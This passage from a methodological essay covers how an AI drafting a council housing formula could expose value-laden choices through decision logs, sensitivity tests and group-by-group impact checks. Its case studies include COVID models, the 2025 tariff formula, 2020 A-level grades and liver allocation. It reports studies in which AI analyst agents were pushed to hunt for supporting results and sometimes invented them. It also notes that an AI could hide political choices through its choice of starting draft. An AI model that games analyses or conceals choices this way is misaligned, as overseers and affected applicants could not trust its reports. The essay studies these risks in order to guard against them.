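The reports left out more than this figure suggests, because a reader working from the text alone could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses. Presumably many of the others were mentioned too vaguely to reconstruct, for example with a phrase like "handled missing data appropriately" that doesn't give the method. At the same rates, a report on the council's 300 parameters would omit 21 to 27 of them, and a councillor who read it carefully would be unable to recover about 108 in all. For human analysts, the share of recoverable decisions was lower, at about 53%, though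 only 19 of their scripts were available. The council should therefore have the list made from the code, whether a person or an AI writes the formula.

A standard checklist of choices would take less work but would have gaps. Balaji and colleagues took their AI analyses from an earlier study by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, who had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories. About a third of the 1,120 items did not fit any of them. A checklist can include only the choices its writer expects, and these agents were free to choose their own methods. Some made choices that few people would think to list, such as turning off all the software's warnings.

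Balaji and colleagues compared the decision points their system found with a shorter list of 11 from the same study. The system found at least ten of the 11, but the list omitted 60% of the most common decision points the system found, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached.

A checklist can still catch choices that a comparison of drafts misses. If the checklist includes the question "How does the formula define a household?", the AI has to give its definition even when all 50 drafts use the same one. The council would benefit from using both methods and adding to the checklist whenever a comparison reveals a new choice.

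### Questions that have no code

Some of the council's most important choices come before any code is written. The council asked for a formula that puts need first, and the AI had to decide what "need" means. It could mean how bad someone's current home is, or how much harm another year there would do.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system for choices of this kind. A user asks an open-ended question, such as whether we should fear death, and the system presents the decisions an answer depends on. One is whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. The user picks an option at each decision until they reach an answer, and can then go back to see where a different option would have led. AI agents build these paths by proposing decisions and options, checking that the options are distinct and that none is missing, and repairing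 any that fail. Experts helped adapt the checks to philosophy, poetry and specifying how an AI should respond to controversial requests.

In a study of 15 people, participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. But they always used it after a more conventional method, so some of the benefit may have come from doing the task a second time. Their impressions also cannot show whether the system found all the important decisions.

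The system does not show how a model reached an answer it has already given. Ye and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes down often does not match the computation that produced its answer, so they aim to identify decisions that an expert in the field would recognise as important. That may be enough for the council, because knowing that "need" has two reasonable meanings matters more to the councillors than knowing why the AI chose one of them.

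### Choices that nobody can reconstruct

These methods work only if someone can still find the choices. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that nobody can fully account for the choices in large climate models. Parker sets out Winsberg's argument step by step in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*.

Scientists estimate the probability of a given amount of warming from the spread of results across today's climate models. That spread depends on choices that modellers made over many years, such as which physical process to add next and how to simplify it. The evidence often didn't settle these choices, and Winsberg argues that they then depended on social values. For example, modellers prioritised predicting surface temperature and droughts because these matter more to society than, say, the average height of a particular pressure level in the atmosphere.

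Winsberg argues that nobody can now correct for this influence. To do so, a scientist would have to judge how every choice in a model should affect her confidence in its results. But other people made many of those choices, sometimes decades ago, and the effect of each depends on the others. Social values therefore remain in what he calls the "nooks and crannies" of the models and influence the probabilities that scientists report.

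Parker accepts that some influence may be unavoidable but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. Her first objection is that practical reasons can also fill the gap. Modellers may add a process because they already have the code for it, because they understand it better than the alternatives, or because a leading group has added it. Her second is that scientists should not report such precise probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. A different choice years ago might have moved a precise estimate from 75% to 78%, but the outcome would still be "likely".

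Parker's first objection is less reassuring for a council than for a climate scientist. Suppose the AI counts only completed years of waiting because the database stores whole numbers. Its reason is purely practical, but the choice is still political, because a family that has waited eight and a half years could miss out on a home because of it. A log should also include choices made for convenience and give the real reason for each.

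Her second objection helps with only some of the council's work. A forecast that the city will need "between 200 and 300" ground-floor flats may still hold after many small changes in method. But the points formula has to rank applicants, and a single point can decide who gets a home.

An AI that logs its work from the start avoids much of the problem Winsberg describes, because it can note each choice and its alternatives before anyone forgets them. It still cannot work out every combined effect, because even if each of the 300 parameters had only two options, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible formulas. The AI can use the "depends on" column to warn the council that the part-year rule matters more at some weights than at others, but only if it has noticed the connection. It will also fail to log choices it doesn't notice making, so the council should have a second system compare the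 log with the code.

The log helps least with choices that the AI inherits, which may include a software package's default settings, categories from the council's old database, and habits from its own training. Other people made those choices, often without recording why, which is the situation Winsberg describes. The AI can at least log the ones it recognises as inherited. Councillors who read an entry such as "copied from the previous scheme, reason unknown" would not learn whose values lay behind the number, but they would know that nobody had considered it for the new scheme.

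## Outcome sensitivity: whether the choice changes the result

If every applicant keeps the same place on the housing list whether the AI rounds half-points up or down, the councillors have no reason to spend time on rounding. Outcome sensitivity is therefore a sensible first test for the council's 300 parameters. It is also the easiest to automate, because the AI can change a setting, rerun the formula and compare the results.

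### Three rules for claims that contain values

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, reached a similar test while working on a different problem. Scientists often make claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. She calls these mixed claims. One example is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Data can support this only after someone has decided what well-being is, and psychologists variously define it as a good balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as functioning well. The council would be making a mixed claim if it announced that its formula houses people in greater need sooner.

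Alexandrova sees two dangers in such claims. One is inattention, when scientists fail to notice the value judgements they are making. She mentions a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means. The other is imposition, when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reasons to reject. She proposes three rules to guard against both:

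1. Unearth the value presuppositions in methods and measures, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the finding holds under rival values.
3. If it does not, consult the relevant parties.

The second rule saves a lot of work. Alexandrova hopes that good measures of child well-being pick out conditions that count as good on every major theory, in which case nobody has to settle which theory is right. Income is a harder case because Kahneman and Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth promotes well-being therefore depends on the measure. Alexandrova wants researchers, policy users and a representative sample of the people affected to deliberate together on such choices. Her model is a British consultation from 2010 to 2012, in which the Office for National Statistics asked the public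 what a measure of national well-being should include.

For the council, the first rule produces the list of parameters, the second is the sensitivity test, and the third is the flag.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, doubts that scientists need new rules, because they can state their findings conditionally, as in "if well-being is life satisfaction, then happiness does not always promote it". This deals with inattention by showing readers the definition, and with imposition because the scientist never says that it is the best one. Alexandrova had already considered this and objected that someone must still choose which definitions to study, that value judgements recur throughout the research, and that a strict division of labour would waste what scientists learn about values from their work. Peters replies that decision-makers who ignored this knowledge would simply be doing their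 job badly.

A conditional statement is a good form for a flag. "If a year of waiting earns one point, the man gets the home, and if it earns three, the family does" gives a councillor most of the information she needs. But the council can't allocate homes conditionally, and 300 conditions would be too many to read, so it still needs a test for which conditions to leave out. Peters also concedes that a small scientific elite could do perfectly objective research on an obscure theory of well-being, and says people could still object to this on moral grounds. Housing applicants would have that kind of objection, so the council has a reason to follow Alexandrova's third rule even if Peters is right about objectivity.

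### Changing one parameter at a time

In the simplest test, the AI changes one parameter to another defensible value and leaves the rest as drafted. It then runs the formula and records how the result changed, for example by counting how many of the next 100 homes would go to a different household. Testing two alternatives for each of 300 parameters takes 601 runs, including the original. A points formula is simple enough for a computer to finish them in minutes.

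A more informative version is to find the switching value, which is the parameter value at which the recommended decision changes. If each completed year of waiting earns *w* points, the family in the housing example has 8*w* points and the man in the wheelchair has 12 + 2*w*. Their scores are equal when *w* is 2, so the man gets the home if *w* is lower and the family gets it if *w* is higher. Since the council could reasonably choose any value from 1 to 3, its choice decides who gets the home. If no reasonable council would go above 1.5, the man would always get it, and this pair of applicants would give the AI no reason to flag the weight.

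Switching values show that there is a decision to make, and they also make it easier. A councillor may have no idea whether a year of waiting is worth 1.6 points or 2.3, but she can probably say whether one applicant's six extra years on the list should outweigh another's disability. A real list has thousands of applicants and a switching value for almost every pair, so the AI would need to report the weights at which the most homes would go to different applicants.

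### How two harmless-looking parameters can change the result

Changing one parameter at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. Suppose the AI's draft gives one point for each year of waiting, up to 10 points. The council could also reasonably give three points a year, or raise the limit to 30.

| | Limit of 10 points for waiting | Limit of 30 points for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One point a year | Man leads 14 to 8 | Man leads 14 to 8 |
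| Three points a year | Man leads 18 to 10 | Family leads 24 to 18 |

The AI first raises the draft's weight to three, but the man still gets the home because the limit keeps the family at 10 points. It then restores the weight and raises the limit to 30, which changes nothing because the family has only eight points. Changing either parameter alone makes no difference for these two applicants, but changing both gives the home to the family.

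The test's result also depends on the draft. If the AI had started with three points a year and a limit of 30, changing either parameter would have given the home to the man instead of the family, and the test would have marked both as important. An AI that flags parameters this way could hide a political choice by starting from a draft whose other settings keep that choice from changing the result.

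The remedy is to vary parameters together. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how modellers at Cornell University did this when the university was deciding whether to bring students back in 2020. They varied uncertain parameters one at a time, but they also ran 2,000 combinations spread across the plausible ranges of all the parameters. They then fitted a linear model to estimate each parameter's separate effect, which is a reasonable summary unless the parameters interact strongly.

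### Sobol indices

A method named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol measures how parameters affect a model's result, both separately and through their interactions. The analyst gives each parameter a range, runs the model on many combinations of values, and calculates how much of the variance in the result, meaning its spread around the average, comes from each parameter.

The first-order index measures what a parameter does on its own. If *Y* is the result and *X* is the parameter, then

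first-order index = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

E[*Y* | *X*] is the average result when *X* stays at one value and everything else varies. The analyst computes this average for each value of *X*, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of *Y*.

The total-effect index adds the parameter's interactions with all the others:

total-effect index = E[Var(*Y* | all parameters except *X*)] / Var(*Y*)

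Here the analyst fixes every parameter except *X* and measures the variance of the result as *X* changes. She repeats this for many settings of the other parameters, averages the variances, and again divides by the total variance.

In the housing table, let the result be 1 if the family gets the home and 0 if the man does, and suppose the four combinations are equally likely. The results are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.1875. The average result is 0 when the weight is one point a year and 0.5 when it is three. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, and dividing it by 0.1875 gives the weight a first-order index of one third. Changing the weight has no effect when the limit is 10 (a variance of 0) but changes the winner when the limit is 30 (a variance of 0.25). These two variances average 0.125, and dividing that by 0.1875 gives the weight a total-effect index of two thirds.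 The limit has the same two indices.

The gap between one third and two thirds is the interaction that the one-at-a-time test missed. A parameter with a total effect close to zero makes almost no difference to this result under any combination of settings in the ranges tested. When two parameters interact as strongly as these do, the AI should flag them together, because a councillor who sees only the weight can't tell what she is choosing.

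The drawback is the number of runs. *DEpiABS* (2026), which presents an epidemic simulator, uses a standard sampling plan that needs 1,024 × (2*d* + 2) runs for *d* parameters, or 616,448 runs for 300 parameters. If the housing formula takes a tenth of a second per run, the test takes about 17 hours. A simulation that takes an hour per run would need about 70 years of computing time. *Gaussian Process Emulation for Exploring Complex Infectious Disease Models* describes a common workaround, training a fast statistical imitation of the slow model and calculating the indices from that.

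### A model with 940 parameters

CovidSim, a simulation developed at Imperial College London, helped to turn British policy towards suppressing the coronavirus in the spring of 2020. It has 940 input parameters. In a study published in 2021, a team from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland examined which parameters most affected its predictions. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the team varied 60 parameters and kept the 19 that seemed to matter most. It then ran the model 3,000 times in each of two scenarios, adding runs for parameters that were proving influential.

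Three parameters accounted for about half the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and about two thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with suspected infections isolated. Interactions between parameters accounted for roughly 10% to 20%. If the council's formula behaves similarly, most of its 300 parameters will have little effect on the overall result.

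However, the team did not test the other 880 parameters. Many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the simulation, but experts excluded others on their own judgement. A council that lets an AI shorten the list this way relies on the AI's untested guesses about which parameters are harmless.

The team also held some very political numbers fixed. In one scenario, social distancing and the closure of schools and universities began when new intensive care cases passed 60 a week and stopped when they fell below 15. In the other, the two thresholds were 400 and 300. Ministers should decide how many people may become critically ill before the government closes schools, but the team treated the thresholds as part of the scenario, so it never calculated an index for them. The team warned that the predictions were very sensitive to the scenario, but the two scenarios also assumed different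 rates of infection, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

One of the three highest-ranked parameters, the time before a person becomes infectious, is a property of the virus that policymakers cannot choose. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* separates policy parameters from the others for this kind of analysis. A sensitivity score measures only how much the result changes, so it cannot identify which parameters are policy choices.

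### A disputed fact in the 2025 tariff formula

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every country. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, sets out a formula for the tariff that would bring trade with each country into balance:

rate = (imports − exports) / (4 × 0.25 × imports)

The 4 in the White House's tariff formula measures how strongly Americans cut imports when import prices rise. The 0.25 is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that 4 times 0.25 is 1, so the two parameters cancel out and leave the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%. Vietnam's rate was 46%.

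Critics attacked the value of 0.25. According to *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), from AEI, a Washington think tank, the administration took it from evidence on retail prices, although the formula calls for import prices. The study the administration cited found that tariffs pass through almost fully to import prices, and AEI gives the correct value as 0.945. Tax Foundation's *Trump Reciprocal Tariffs Calculations* also singles out the low value, which USTR justified in a single sentence about retail prices.

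With 0.945 in place of 0.25, the two parameters multiply to 3.78 instead of 1, and Vietnam's rate falls from 46% to 46/3.78, or 12.2%. The 4 is also disputable. USTR acknowledges recent evidence that the figure is near 2 in the long run, and says it used 4 to be conservative. The table gives Vietnam's rate for each combination, after the halving.

| | Pass-through of 0.25 | Pass-through of 0.945 |
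|---|---|---|
| Import response of 4 | 46% | 12.2% |
| Import response of 2 | 92% | 24.3% |

The parameters interact here too. Lowering the import response from 4 to 2 adds 46 percentage points to Vietnam's rate at the official pass-through, but only about 12 at the corrected one.

The minimum rate also creates switching values. China's announced rate of 34% falls to the 10% floor once the pass-through reaches 0.85, which lies between the official value and the critics' value. Vietnam's rate would reach the floor only at 1.15, where import prices would rise by more than the tariff. In AEI's recalculation, 45 of the 57 places with rates above 10% drop to the floor, so the pass-through value largely determines whether the policy sets a different tariff for each country or much the same one for all.

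The pass-through deserves attention on any test of outcome sensitivity, but it is a question of fact. People who want high tariffs and people who want none should agree on how much import prices rise after a tariff. An AI should therefore flag the number as a disputed fact. If it offered the president 0.25 and 0.945 as if they were two policies, it would be inviting him to decide how prices behave. The flag would define the quantity, give the evidence for each value and the tariff that follows from it, and go to economists first. The president would need to see it only if real uncertainty remained. He would then be choosing which way to err, as USTR did when it picked the import response that produced lower tariffs.

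The halving needs a different flag. No evidence could show that half is the right fraction, and someone who wanted tougher tariffs could reasonably have asked for the full rate. The same is true of the 10% minimum and the aim of balancing trade with each country separately. When flagging choices like these, the AI should set out the options and what each would do to prices, trade and relations with other countries, without suggesting that research will eventually find the answer.

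President Trump seems to have made the largest of these choices himself. In February he had ordered a study of other countries' tariffs, taxes and trade barriers, and Treasury & Risk's *This Is the Formula Trump's Team Used to Calculate Tariffs* (2025) notes that the order did not list trade balances among the things to examine. Officials prepared several formulas that accounted for the barriers, according to news reports cited in National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs*, but Trump chose the one that used trade deficits. The public had less chance to notice the choice because the board at the announcement presented the results as tariffs that other countries charged the United States.

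The formula set Vietnam's rate only briefly. By October 2025 the rate was 20%, according to USTR's *The United States and Viet Nam Reach a Framework for an Agreement*. Elevate GA's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026) notes that a Supreme Court decision later nullified the tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers.

### Using many AI analysts to test a result

All these calculations require alternatives, which AI agents can supply by doing the same job many times, as the comparison of football analyses showed. The agents' answers also show how much the result depends on choices that nobody specified.

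Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate. The hypotheses concerned red cards in football, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on four language models and were given one of five personas (sets of instructions). One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results or serious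 methodological errors. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

Agents with the same data and question often reached opposite conclusions, and the persona made a large difference. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the persona that encouraged hunting for support than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs in which agents were hunting for support and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. A council that asks for 50 drafts should therefore keep a copy of its instructions, because an official who asks for drafts that favour long-standing applicants could present the results as the recommendations of 50 independent analysts.

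The council could also copy a test by Bertran and colleagues, who gave the agents one human team's written method from the football study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the unwritten decisions did not change the conclusion. Once the councillors have settled ten flagged choices, the AI could fix those ten and have 50 agents choose the other 290 settings independently. If nearly all the homes still go to the same people, the councillors have some reassurance that they saw the choices that mattered. If not, the AI has missed something, even if no single parameter looked important when it tested them one at a time.

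### 150 agents and one stock market fund

One choice decided the result even more clearly in a study of financial data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. Each agent worked alone on six questions, such as whether trading volume had risen or fallen. The agents then revised their work twice, first after receiving written reviews from other AI agents and again after reading the five top-rated reports. The experiment imitated a human study with 343 researchers.

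Agents who measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those who measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variance in their answers. Both answers can be correct, because investors can trade fewer shares for more money when share prices rise. The agents disagreed about what "volume" meant, much as councillors might disagree about what "need" means.

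The peer reviews barely changed the spread of answers. Reading the top-rated reports narrowed it sharply among agents who used the same type of measure, but apparently because the agents imitated them. On the volume question, 87% of the agents who had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars. If the council lets its agents read one another's drafts, their agreement will be very weak evidence that the formula is sound.

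Agents can also agree because they share a habit. All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams had used a year-to-year comparison, although the wording of the task may partly explain this. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI's models, 34 measured volume in shares. The spread of answers fell from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7, so a researcher who had used only those agents would have concluded that the definition of volume hardly mattered.

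Gao and Xiao responded by designing a system that lists the options directly. One agent reads a published study with its data and lists the study's choices. A second rejects invalid options before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. For each choice, the system calculates an invalidation rate, which is how much the share of analyses supporting the published conclusion changes from one option to another. In one paper, 58% of analyses supported the conclusion with the published definition of the outcome and 2% did with an alternative, so the invalidation rate was 56 percentage points.

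They tested ten published papers at a typical cost of $56 each. The share of valid analyses that supported a paper's conclusion ranged from none to all, and the papers mostly did not discuss the choices most able to overturn their conclusions. Five papers described their results as robust when their own data did not support this. The most useful feature for the council is the order of work. If the AI decides which weights are defensible before it knows who would get a home under each, it can't leave some out because they would undermine its draft.

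### Choosing the range, the result and the options

Somebody still has to choose the range, and that choice determines whether a parameter such as the waiting-time weight appears to matter. The CovidSim team set one range at 20% from the usual value and acknowledged that it could just as well have picked 15%. Sobol indices have the same problem, since nobody can calculate them without first choosing the ranges. A switching value doesn't need a range, so the AI can report that the family gets the home at any weight above two and let the councillors decide whether such a weight is reasonable.

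Somebody also has to choose which result to measure. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) tests three assumptions in an epidemic model. Replacing permanent immunity with immunity that fades after 180 days raised the peak of infections by 22.3% and deaths by 15,240. Assuming mostly severe cases instead of mostly mild ones raised the peak by only 8.1%, but deaths by 31,100. An official who worries about the peak would therefore rank severity last of the three assumptions, while one who worries about deaths would rank it first. Changing a housing formula raises the same problem, because it can change which families get housed without changing how many.

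The score also reflects only the options tested. As Gao and Xiao note, an analysis that no agent proposes has no effect on it. They also found two papers in which no valid analysis supported the conclusion, yet every choice in those papers had an invalidation rate of zero. A low score means only that switching between the listed options makes little difference.

A result can stay the same under every option because all the options share the same one-sided framing. Under the tariff formula, a country that bought more from the United States than it sold there got the 10% minimum, whatever values the administration chose for the import response and the pass-through. A sensitivity test of those values would flag nothing, but such a country could fairly ask why it faced a tariff at all, or why its trade balance should decide the matter. To catch this, the test would have to include a formula based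 on actual trade barriers, as the president's February order had envisaged. Similarly, the council's 50 drafts might give the same result for every home only because they all measure need by the state of an applicant's current housing.

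## Distributive impact: who gains and who loses from the choice

If 100 homes become free next year, 100 households will move in whether a year of waiting earns one point or three. A test of outcome sensitivity shows how many of those homes would go to a different household, but not what kinds of household gain or lose. For example, a new rounding rule and a new weight for waiting might each reassign 23 homes. The rounding rule might leave disabled people, homeless people and long-waiting families with as many homes as before, while the new weight might take most of the 23 away from disabled people.

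### Comparing the results group by group

The AI can tell these two changes apart by recalculating each affected group's result under each defensible option. It then subtracts each group's lowest result from its highest, and the largest difference is the parameter's score for distributive impact. The table shows the test applied to the waiting-time weight, using invented figures and counting each household in only one group.

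| Points per year of waiting | Disabled applicants | Homeless applicants | Families waiting over five years | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 | 24 | 18 | 20 | 100 |
| Two | 30 | 22 | 29 | 19 | 100 |
| Three | 21 | 20 | 41 | 18 | 100 |
| *Largest shift* | *17* | *4* | *23* | *2* | *0* |

The weight is used to score 23 homes. A flag should include the whole table, because a councillor who sees only the number 23 can't tell who would lose.

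Counting only homes makes small groups' losses look unimportant. Suppose "everyone else" includes 12 young people leaving foster care. Four of them get a home if the setting is one point a year, but only one does if it is three. A loss of three homes looks minor next to 23, but it is three quarters of what the group would have had. The AI should also record each shift as a share of the group's own result.

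A large shift doesn't prove that an option is unfair. Points for disability exist to favour disabled people, and a council may decide that the current points favour them too much or too little. The test only identifies choices in which one group gains at another's expense.

### Weighting money by income

Many policies distribute money, and analysts usually add up the gains and losses. Suppose a policy gives £100 to someone who earns £15,000 a year and costs £120 to someone who earns £60,000. The sum is a loss of £20. But £100 probably matters more to the person on £15,000, and economists can allow for this with distributional weights:

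weight = (average income / person's income)^η

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. When η is 0, every pound counts equally. If the average income is £30,000 and η is 1, the gain doubles to £200, the loss halves to £60, and the policy comes out £140 ahead. For any η, the result is

100 × 2^η − 120 × 2^−η

This is zero when η is about 0.13, so the policy fails below that value and passes above it.

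An ordinary sum of costs and benefits is also a choice about weights, because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies analyse regulations, made this argument in 2023 when it replied to public comments on its guidance. Some critics said that cost-benefit analysis should test only whether the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers. Others objected that nobody can measure η precisely or verify comparisons of welfare between people. OMB accepted that η is uncertain, but pointed out that the winners are unlikely to compensate anyone in practice.

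In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) sets η at 1.3 and divides the national median income, rather than the average, by the median income of the affected group. It requires analysts to show weighted figures beside unweighted ones. Yet HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0 for essentially the same quantity when it compares costs and benefits in different years, although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

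The American guidance, Circular A-4, has changed twice. The 2003 version asked agencies for a separate description of distributional effects, according to Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that the November 2023 version let agencies apply weights with an η of 1.4, though they still had to publish the traditional figures. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) directed the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one. An AI trained on the 2023 rules could still apply 1.4, so it should state which guidance it is following.

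In the £100 example, the policy has a weighted net gain of about £197 at the British value of η and £218 at the former American one. Because the policy passes at both values, the only real argument is over whether to use weights at all, and the AI should flag that choice. If the richer person lost £650 instead of £120, the result would change sign at an η of 1.35. The policy would then fail at the British value and pass at the former American one, so the AI would need to flag the exact value too.

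Weights can't replace the group-by-group table. They adjust for income, so the council can't use them to compare disability with waiting, and they produce a single total that again hides how each group is affected.

### Small classes in England's 2020 A-level grades

England cancelled its A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend, in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject (Ofqual, *Executive summary*, 2020). Many teachers were optimistic, so Ofqual used a statistical model, based largely on each school's past results, to work out how many of its students should get each grade. It then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

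A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of a very small class, so where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, Ofqual let the teachers' grades stand. Above about 15 entries it relied on the model, and in between it combined the two. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) has a section on these small entries. The statistical reason was sound, but the rule let small classes, and not large ones, benefit from their teachers' optimistic grading. Private schools have many small classes, whereas state sixth-form colleges tend to have large ones.

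Ofqual disclosed this choice in a blog post of 24 July, *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020), which listed the treatment of small cohorts among its decisions "about the detail". Before the results came out, Ofqual (2020) also told MPs to expect A-level results about 2% higher than in 2019, with the vast majority of grades within one grade of the teachers' own. Those figures were for the whole country. Ofqual published the results by type of school on 13 August, the day students received their grades, in analyses that its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) later revisited.

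At private schools, the share of grades that were A or A* had risen 4.7 percentage points, from 43.9% to 48.6%. At state comprehensives it had risen from 19.8% to 21.8%, and at sixth-form and further education colleges by only 0.3 points. Private schools gained more than twice as many points as comprehensives, but in relative terms both increased their share of top grades by roughly a tenth. The colleges gained least on either measure. A note on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records that on 17 August the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead.

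A group-by-group test would very likely have raised a flag if it had included type of school. Ofqual could have compared the results of letting teachers' grades stand for small classes, for all classes and for none. Schools had submitted their grades by mid-June, so it had about two months to do this. Ofqual did check for differences by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and socio-economic status, and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. But the same grades caused an outcry when people compared them by type of school.

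With the flag, ministers would have chosen between two flawed rules before students opened their results, though the flag would not have given them a better one. Applying the model to tiny classes would have given some students grades based on almost no evidence, and accepting every teacher's grade would have rewarded schools whose teachers graded optimistically.

### A five-year limit in the UK's liver allocation score

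On 20 March 2018, the UK introduced a national scheme for offering livers from donors after brain death. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its patients by need. The new scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating TBS estimates methods* defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

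The score ignores anything that happens after five years. In an invented example, a younger patient would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, and an older patient would live 1 year without and 12 with. The table shows how many years of gain the score would count for each patient under different time limits.

| Survival counted up to | Younger patient gains | Older patient gains | Who ranks higher |
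|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 | 4 | Older |
| 10 years | 7.5 | 9 | Older |
| 15 years | 12.5 | 11 | Younger |
| No limit | 27.5 | 11 | Younger |

The order of these two patients changes at 13.5 years, so an analyst who tested limits of five and ten years would miss the change. Real scores average over many possible survival times, which makes the change more gradual.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) calculated scores for people with chronic liver disease who were ill enough to join the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill on three standard measures, but the older group's median benefit score was 1,317 days, against 706 for the younger group. The model predicted that older patients would die sooner without a transplant, which raised their scores, and the five-year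 limit removed most of the advantage that younger patients would have had after a transplant.

The formula was public, and its developers tested it. Allen and colleagues describe simulations of allocation by need, by survival after transplant and by benefit. The main outcomes were total deaths on the waiting list and patients' total life years. Comparing age groups would have required no new data, because the transplant registry records every patient's age. A gap of nearly two to one would have exceeded any sensible threshold for raising a flag.

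It is less obvious what recommendation should have accompanied that flag. Attia and colleagues found that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, but also that death rates became equal across the age range. A short limit also has a technical justification, since forecasts of survival over 15 years are presumably less reliable than forecasts over five. But the public or its representatives should still decide how much a 30-year-old's later decades count, and a statistician who picks five years because the data are good makes that decision for them.

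### Choosing groups, and what the data hide

Ofqual needed to consider school type, and the liver scheme's designers needed to consider age. Any standard list of groups can omit the one that matters. OMB considered naming groups that every agency must compare, but decided that the important ones differ too much between regulations. Some commenters had warned that agencies given discretion would analyse distribution only when it suited them, and an AI defending its own draft could do the same. The council should therefore set a core list before anyone sees results, starting with the characteristics that equality law protects, and let the AI add groups but not remove them.

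The average loss also depends on how wide each group is. If a rule costs every household in the poorest tenth £500 and affects nobody else, the average loss is £500 for that tenth, £200 for the poorest quarter and £50 for the whole population. OMB similarly warns about summarising by quarters when only the poorest tenth is affected.

Often there are no data on who belongs to a group. A council may not know which applicants are disabled, and the people who struggle most with forms may be the ones who never filled in the form. It could run a survey or estimate from neighbourhoods, but an AI that guesses ethnicity from surnames will misclassify many people and may offend others. It can also be hard to establish who bears a financial cost. One of OMB's reviewers gave the example of a limit on carbon emissions, whose cost may fall on producers, on workers through lower wages, or on consumers through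 higher prices. If the AI cannot test the effect on a group, it should record the result as unknown, because readers could mistake a blank cell for no effect.

Checking more groups produces more false alarms. Comparing 40 groups on each of 300 parameters means 12,000 comparisons. Even if no parameter had a real effect, a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 600 of them. The shifts are exact for this year's applicants, because the AI has rerun the formula on them, but chance matters because the council will use the formula on different people next year. If four of the 12 care leavers happen to sit just above the cut-off, a trivial rounding rule could look like a policy against care leavers. A much stricter statistical threshold would remove most of these false alarms, but would also hide real losses in small groups. It would be better to check whether the same shift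 appears among last year's applicants.

Averages can also hide severe losses within a group. Suppose a new rule gives 990 disabled applicants £10 each and takes £900 from each of the other ten, who need expensive equipment. The group gains £900, or 90p per person, so the test shows a small improvement. The AI should also report how many people lose and how much the worst-affected lose. For the housing formula, it could list the applicants with the most urgent needs who get a home under one option but not another.

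### Searching for groups that nobody listed

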